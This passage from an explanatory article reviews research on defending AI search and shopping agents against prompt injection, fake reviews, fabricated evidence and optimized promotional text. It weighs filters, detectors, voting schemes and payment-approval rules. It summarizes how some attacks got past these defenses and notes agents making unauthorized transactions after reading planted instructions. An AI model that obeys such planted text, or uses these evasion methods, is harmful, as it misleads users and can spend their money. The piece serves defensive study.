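Chance strongly affected which names survived, and repeated runs ended with different winners. When the question was about the best streamers on Twitch, a video site, one streamer went from appearing in half of the first answers to appearing in all of them five rounds later, while a rival who was named more often at first disappeared. A seller could try to exploit this by publishing articles based on the answers that happened to include its product, though Druck and Smith did not test deliberate manipulation.

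In the most realistic version of the simulations, the model's articles competed with the original pages in a search, and between 74% and 83% of runs still collapsed, depending on the model version and question type. But nobody else published anything during these simulations. On the live web, new tests, reviews and products keep appearing, and different AI systems write different articles. The simulations show that narrowing can happen quickly when one model keeps retrieving its own work, but they don't show whether it will happen to search as a whole, or how fast.

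## Which defenses work?

Developers have made real progress against planted instructions, but much less against false evidence. Most defenses against false evidence either fail against slightly different attacks or remove a large share of honest pages and products. Limiting what an agent may do by itself reduces the harm when a page misleads it, but doesn't improve the agent's recommendations.

### Spam filters and hidden text

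A manipulative page first has to get past the search engine's spam filters. Search companies have improved these for more than two decades, so *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) treats a high search rank as evidence that a page is reliable. But an agent that searches widely gives a bad page more chances to get through. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) added one fake news article per question to an archive, then asked forecasting systems about share prices, sport, politics and economic data. On the stock questions, a system that searched once retrieved the fake article in 17% of runs, while two systems that ran many searches retrieved it in 88% and 90%. Each archive held only a few thousand passages, so rates on the open web would probably be lower.

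Software can also work out how a browser would display a page and discard text that a human visitor would not see because it is transparent, tiny or off the screen. Legitimate pages hide text too, for example in menus that open on a click and in image descriptions for blind visitors, so a strict rule would lose some useful content. Manipulators can respond by putting their claims in visible text. In SearchGEO, openly displayed fake sources worked much better than hidden claims.

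### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter looks for text that a language model finds hard to predict. For a passage of *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*t*ᵢ | earlier tokens) )

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each token *t*ᵢ. If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. A string of nonsense tokens can score in the thousands. Some filters score a few tokens at a time, so that a long, normal description can't hide a short string.

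Fluent text passes perplexity filters because its tokens are easy to predict. In *SCI-Defense*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested one such filter on 1,152 promotional texts written with CORE, the draft-and-revise method of Jin and colleagues. With its limit set to flag about 1% of honest listings, the filter caught 3% of the step-by-step arguments and 5% of the fake reviews. Jin and colleagues' filter had stopped nearly all the arguments, perhaps because its limit was stricter. A stricter limit would also remove more honest text, and since machine-written text tends to have low perplexity, it could even remove more human writing than machine writing.

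Perplexity filters are more useful against token strings, but only with a suitable limit. SCI-Defense, the detection system built by Yu and colleagues, includes a perplexity filter with a limit of 20,000. It caught 22% of 1,776 strings from StealthRank. On those product texts, a limit of about 8,800 would have caught more while flagging only 1% of honest descriptions.

### Detecting persuasion

The main part of SCI-Defense looks for attempts to persuade. A language model scores each listing from 0 to 1 on five devices: appeals to authority, social proof such as inflated user numbers, urgency, attacks on competitors, and a guided story that leads to a verdict. The system combines the scores *s*ⱼ as follows:

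*S* = max( Σ *w*ⱼ*s*ⱼ , *b*(*m*) )

*b*(*m*) = 0.5 + 0.6(*m* − 0.65) if *m* is at least 0.65, and 0 otherwise

The weights *w*ⱼ add up to 1, and *m* is the highest of the five scores. If *S* reaches 0.55, the system moves the listing to the bottom of the ranking. For example, a fake review that had lifted a car hose from tenth place to first scored 0.9 for its guided story. That makes *b* equal to 0.65, so the system flags the listing regardless of its other scores. A listing with a top score of 0.7 gets 0.53 and usually passes.

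SCI-Defense caught 90% of the arguments and 96% of the reviews. It wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest texts, which would be about 1,200 listings in a shop with 100,000 honest ones. It records which device triggered each flag, so a seller can appeal. It also blocked 449 of the 467 attacks that had moved a product or page into the top three. On a smaller set of attacks, paraphrasing or shortening every listing blocked about as many as SCI-Defense, but pushed 4.0% to 4.5% of honest products out of the top three, compared with 0.6% for SCI-Defense.

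The test favored the detector in some ways. GPT-4o mini wrote the attacks, ranked the products and judged the text, and a model may easily recognize its own style of persuasion. The attacks were also unusually long, and a simple length limit caught more than 80% of them. When Yu and colleagues cut the attacks to the length of an honest listing, 17.5% to 19% reached the top three, down from 51%. But SCI-Defense at its normal setting barely lowered that share, to between 15% and 19%. It also caught fewer attacks on general web passages (50% of arguments and 77% of reviews).

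SCI-Defense doesn't check whether a claim is true. It flagged 2.7% of listings to which a model had added statistics, and fewer than 1% of those that claimed to suit every user. The tour operator's invented rating and review count would probably have passed too, because they looked like the figures on rivals' pages.

### Detecting optimization

Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-Flag*, tried to detect GEO itself. They collected 3,200 texts, 2,000 of them optimized in one of eight ways. The rest were human-written pages from before October 2022, copies of those pages with AI-corrected grammar and phrasing, and ordinary AI-written articles.

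Existing detectors often confused optimization with AI writing. Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, wrongly flagged about 80% of the ordinary AI-written articles. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 99% of the pages with openly manipulative text of the kind Nestaas and colleagues had used, but only 4% and 7%, respectively, of the pages that people had optimized by hand.

Chu and colleagues therefore trained a small model on pairs of texts. Let *z*(*x*) be the model's score for text *x*, where a higher score means that optimization is more likely. Training adds two penalties:

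- for an original *x*ₒ and its optimized version *x*₉: max(0, 2 − *z*(*x*₉) + *z*(*x*ₒ))
- for an original *x*ₒ and its polished version *x*ₚ: |*z*(*x*ₒ) − *z*(*x*ₚ)|

The first penalty is zero only when optimization raises the score by at least 2. The second grows if AI polishing changes the score in either direction. Together they train the model to respond to optimization and ignore ordinary AI editing.

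The method raised accuracy from 83.9% to 93.1%. It also raised F1, which combines the share of optimized pages caught with the share of flags that are correct, from 0.862 to 0.944. Most of the test pages were optimized, so flagging every page would already have given an F1 of 0.770. The published figures imply that the detector still wrongly flagged about 12% of ordinary AI-written articles and 1% of the human-written pages and their polished copies.

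Those errors matter more on the live web, where fewer pages are optimized. The detector flagged 8.9% of 10,095 pages that Google Search and Gemini had returned for real users' queries. If a quarter of the honest pages were AI-written, more than a third of the flags would be wrong at the same error rates. The detector flagged 16.4% of the pages modified in 2026, but part of that increase could come from growth in ordinary AI writing.

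The detector might also miss new techniques, since its training and test pages used the same eight kinds of optimization. And a flag doesn't mean a page is dishonest. A search company that demoted every flagged page would punish a manufacturer for rewriting accurate noise measurements more clearly.

### Putting credible sources first

An agent's software can reorder search results by who controls the page. In FORGE, their test with invented brands, Luo and Chen put professionally edited pages first, shops next and user-generated content last, without changing any text. Across six open models, the share of answers naming the fake brand fell by about a sixth, from 50.4% to 42.1%. The share fell for every model, and the reordering discarded no legitimate recommendation.

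The effect was probably small because the fake brand stayed in the model's input and some of the altered pages came from edited sites or shops. The rule also ranks an owner's honest forum post below a shop's sales page. A manipulator could respond by paying for an article on a site that looks like a news outlet, as GEO sellers in China already do. Zhang and Stadie note that commercial news indexes also include paid press releases.

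### Training models to ignore instructions

Developers train models to recognize commands in outside text and continue with the user's task. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google does this for Gemini. Staff, automated attackers and outside researchers look for new attacks, and Google adds each one to a catalogue. A model then generates many variations, which Google uses to train Gemini and to update separate detectors. Google leaves some variations out of the detectors' training and uses those to test the detectors.

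Gavish reports that this has made attacks less successful without making Gemini less efficient, but gives no figures. OpenAI's results with its attacking model, GPT-Red, are stronger public evidence that training helps. Attackers can still look for forms of injection that the training did not cover, and Gavish writes that one cannot "solve" this problem and move on.

This training does little against false evidence. A model can often recognize a command without knowing any facts about the world, but recognizing a false claim usually takes such knowledge. A shopping assistant can ignore an order to recommend an air purifier, whether or not the purifier is good, because such an order doesn't belong on a product page. But a false noise measurement looks just like a true one, and the user wants the assistant to use noise measurements. A model that ignored every claim from a stranger would be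 safe but could not search the web. To reject only false claims, it needs information from outside the page.

Chen and colleagues similarly distinguish instructions from evidence. They argue that defenses against false evidence should check where claims come from, whether sources are independent, and whether citations lead to real support.

### Warning prompts

The easiest defense is to tell the model to be careful. Chen and colleagues tested a prompt based on advice from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance. It told the model to examine its sources, check claims against one another and watch for signs of injection. They also tested the default setup of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. The table shows how often the models recommended the manipulator's product.

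| Model | No defense | Warning prompt | OpenClaw setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% |

The warning helped all three models, but Gemini still recommended the product in about a quarter of cases. OpenClaw's setup helped two models but made Gemini more vulnerable to a single fake expert source, raising that attack's success rate by 31.8 percentage points. Chen and colleagues did not determine which part of the setup caused this.

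In FORGE, Luo and Chen warned models to be cautious about unfamiliar brands and to give more weight to claims that several sources supported. The warning instead increased the share of answers naming the fake brand by an average of 10.5 points across 12 models. The share rose by an average of 24 points for the six closed models, including 44 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but fell by about 3 points for the six open ones.

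Luo and Chen suggest that the warning made models consider a brand they would otherwise have passed over. The wording may also have contributed, because a model told to look for agreement between sources would have found the fake brand on the top three pages. Telling models to look for corroboration can therefore help a manipulator who has fabricated it.

The two tests gave opposite results even for the same model. The warning made Gemini 3 Flash safer in SearchGEO but raised its rate by at least 30 points in FORGE. The prompts differed, and only SearchGEO let models run more searches, so a cautious model could check further. Developers would need to test a warning on the exact model and product that will use it.

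Being careful also doesn't enable a model to identify which pages are false. When Zhang and Stadie asked models whether particular news passages were fabricated, the models flagged the fake articles but also nearly half of the genuine ones.

### Checking whether sources agree

Luo and Chen also tested two filters that remove brands from a finished answer. One keeps a brand only if at least four of the ten retrieved pages mention it. This filter removed the fake brand in 90% of cases, but it also removed 52% to 73% of legitimate recommendations, depending on the model. The other keeps a brand only if the same model would have recommended it without searching. It removed the fake brand in 95% of cases, along with 62% to 79% of legitimate recommendations.

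A user who asked for five air purifiers might therefore get only one or two. The second filter would be especially likely to exclude new companies, which a model can't know from its training. The first filter required four pages and FORGE altered only three, so a manipulator who altered one more could get past it.

A better filter would count independent sources instead of pages. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), named after attacks in which one party poses as many, simulates a system that treats every report as independent. The system becomes badly overconfident as more reports repeat the same evidence. The paper notes that the simulation assumes this overlap between reports, so it isn't evidence about how real agents behave.

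Software could check whether sources are independent by looking for shared owners, similar publication dates or citations that lead back to one page. Chen and colleagues recommend independence checks but did not test any. A check would also need to allow for honest copying. If a hundred newspapers print the same news agency story, the check should count them as one source without treating them as suspect. A manipulator could respond by using unrelated domains, different dates and a different writing style on each page.

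### Answering from each source separately

Some systems prevent one page from influencing how a model reads the others. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, call this isolating and then aggregating. If a search retrieves ten pages, the model answers the question ten times, using only one page each time. Software then combines the answers, which it can do by vote if the question is multiple-choice.

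A vote comes with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose a manipulator controls *k*′ of the pages. Among the answers from the remaining pages, let *V*₁ be the votes for the leading answer and *V*₂ the votes for the runner-up. The manipulator can't change the result if

*V*₁ − *V*₂ > *k*′

For example, suppose a shopper asks which of several air purifiers to buy, and one of the ten pages is fake. Of the nine honest pages, five favour purifier A, two favour B and two favour neither. A leads by three votes and the fake page can add only one vote to B, so A wins whatever the fake page contains. If three pages are fake instead, and the seven honest ones give A four votes and B one, A still leads by three. But three fake votes for B would produce a tie, so A is no longer guaranteed to win.

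Written answers are harder to count, because "Everest" and "Mount Everest" mean the same thing. One version of the system extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and has the model write a final answer from the most common keywords. With no attack, a small Mistral model answered 71% of 100 questions about current events correctly with the defense and 69% without it. For 38% of the questions, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer whatever one of the ten pages contained. In actual attacks with one false page, the defense reduced the attack's success rate from 80% to 15%. The system took up to 3.65 times as long to answer with the defense.

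Shen and colleagues keep more of the original text. Their defense also gets an answer from each page, then uses a second model to find answers that contradict each other. It picks the largest set of pages without a contradiction, using search rank to break ties, and the main model reads those pages together. On similar questions, an instruction planted in the top result reduced GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 77% to 49% without the defense, and from 76% to 70% with it. Their proof assumes that at most a fifth of the pages are malicious and that the second model rarely misses a contradiction.

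#### When one party controls most sources

All these guarantees depend on honest pages outnumbering malicious ones. When half of the ten pages were malicious, Xiang and colleagues could no longer guarantee any correct answers. If one party controls most of the pages, a vote favours that party, and choosing the largest consistent set can remove the honest pages. *RAGSentinel* (2026), which removes pages that look unusual to a separate model, also needs most pages to be honest.

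That assumption is reasonable for a question about the world's highest mountain. It fails when someone searches for an invented product by name, as in Ye and colleagues' test, because the manipulator wrote every page that mentions the product.

Far fewer fake pages can sway a recommendation. If seven honest pages each recommend a different restaurant, three fake pages that name the same one would win the vote, with three votes against one for each of the others. Shen and colleagues' method could also struggle here, because honest pages that recommend different restaurants may appear to contradict one another. Most of the published tests use questions with one correct answer, so they don't show how well these methods work for shopping.

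Some attacks succeed even on factual questions. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) tested a defense that answers from each passage separately and then takes a vote. This reduced an attack's success rate from 57.5% to 38.2% with five passages and to 31.4% with ten. Adding two defenses at the search stage reduced it to 21.3%, but answers took 11 times as long.

Zhang and Stadie tested a similar defense and a filter on forecasts. Without a defense, one fake article reversed 74% to 82% of the forecasts that had pointed the other way. The first defense divided the news archive into parts, made a separate forecast from each and took the median. The filter used a model to remove passages it judged to be fabricated.

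Both defenses stopped a single fake article, but an attacker could easily get around either one. Publishing rewritten copies of the article could put it in several parts of the archive, which defeated one defense, and changing one figure in a genuine article got it past the other, a filter. Together, the defenses stopped both workarounds when the attacker published four articles, but failed against 16 altered copies of genuine news. They also changed 29% of decisions when there was no attack, discarded 39% of the genuine news that the system retrieved, and needed 48 model calls instead of one.

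Zhang and Stadie add that only the owner of an archive can divide it, so a system that searches the open web can't use their first defense. Such a system can still answer from each retrieved page separately, but it can't stop one manipulator's pages from filling the search results.

### Showing sources to the user

Links in a model's answer let users check it against its sources. They place no burden on honest publishers and may bring them visitors, but they work only if people open them and can judge what they find. A page can also cite supporting sources that its own publisher created.

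Chu and colleagues checked 6,663 citations on pages their detector had flagged and rated 69% as hard to verify, because the cited source had little editorial accountability or was difficult to open. A hard-to-verify citation doesn't mean the claim is false. Chu and colleagues did not check citations on unflagged pages, so it's unclear whether citations on optimized pages are harder to verify than those on other pages.

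A second model can review the sources before the user sees the answer, but this helps only if the review can change the answer. One of the forecasting systems that Zhang and Stadie tested has a supervisor model, which identified the fake articles as weakly sourced. The system had no rule for acting on that finding, so the articles could still affect the forecast.

A company may not notice the manipulation from its accuracy figures either. The attacked forecasts were right more often when the manipulator's chosen direction was correct, and wrong more often when it was not. These effects nearly cancelled out, so average accuracy barely changed.

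### Approval for payments and installations

The last defense limits what an agent can do after it has read text from strangers. Google uses fixed rules for this, according to Gavish. These rules can require the user's confirmation, clean up web addresses that might carry private data, and restrict which tools an agent uses in sequence. Google can update them quickly when it learns of a new attack, without retraining a model.

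Requiring user approval can work even when a model follows a planted instruction. If the software won't release a payment until the user approves it, a hidden order to send $5,000 only produces an approval request that the user didn't expect. The rule has to be in the software that controls the payment. A rule in the model's prompt is weaker because the model may not follow it. In OpenAI's office tests, models given rules on when to ask for approval still made some unauthorized transactions.

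User approval is less useful when false evidence has made the action look sensible. The fake Python documentation that Zscaler found claimed that a $3 licence would fix an installation error. A programmer who had asked an agent to fix that error might approve the payment, because the request fits the task and the amount is small. A user who asks for an add-on and receives an exact installation command has little reason to suspect that the add-on's reviews are fake.

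An agent's approval request would be more useful if it included facts from outside the pages the agent has read, such as who published the package, how long it has existed and whether the seller is on an approved list. Spending limits and isolated test environments can reduce the damage if the user still approves a harmful action. These checks would slow honest purchases and make it harder for new sellers to get approved. Users who see too many requests may also start approving them without reading them.
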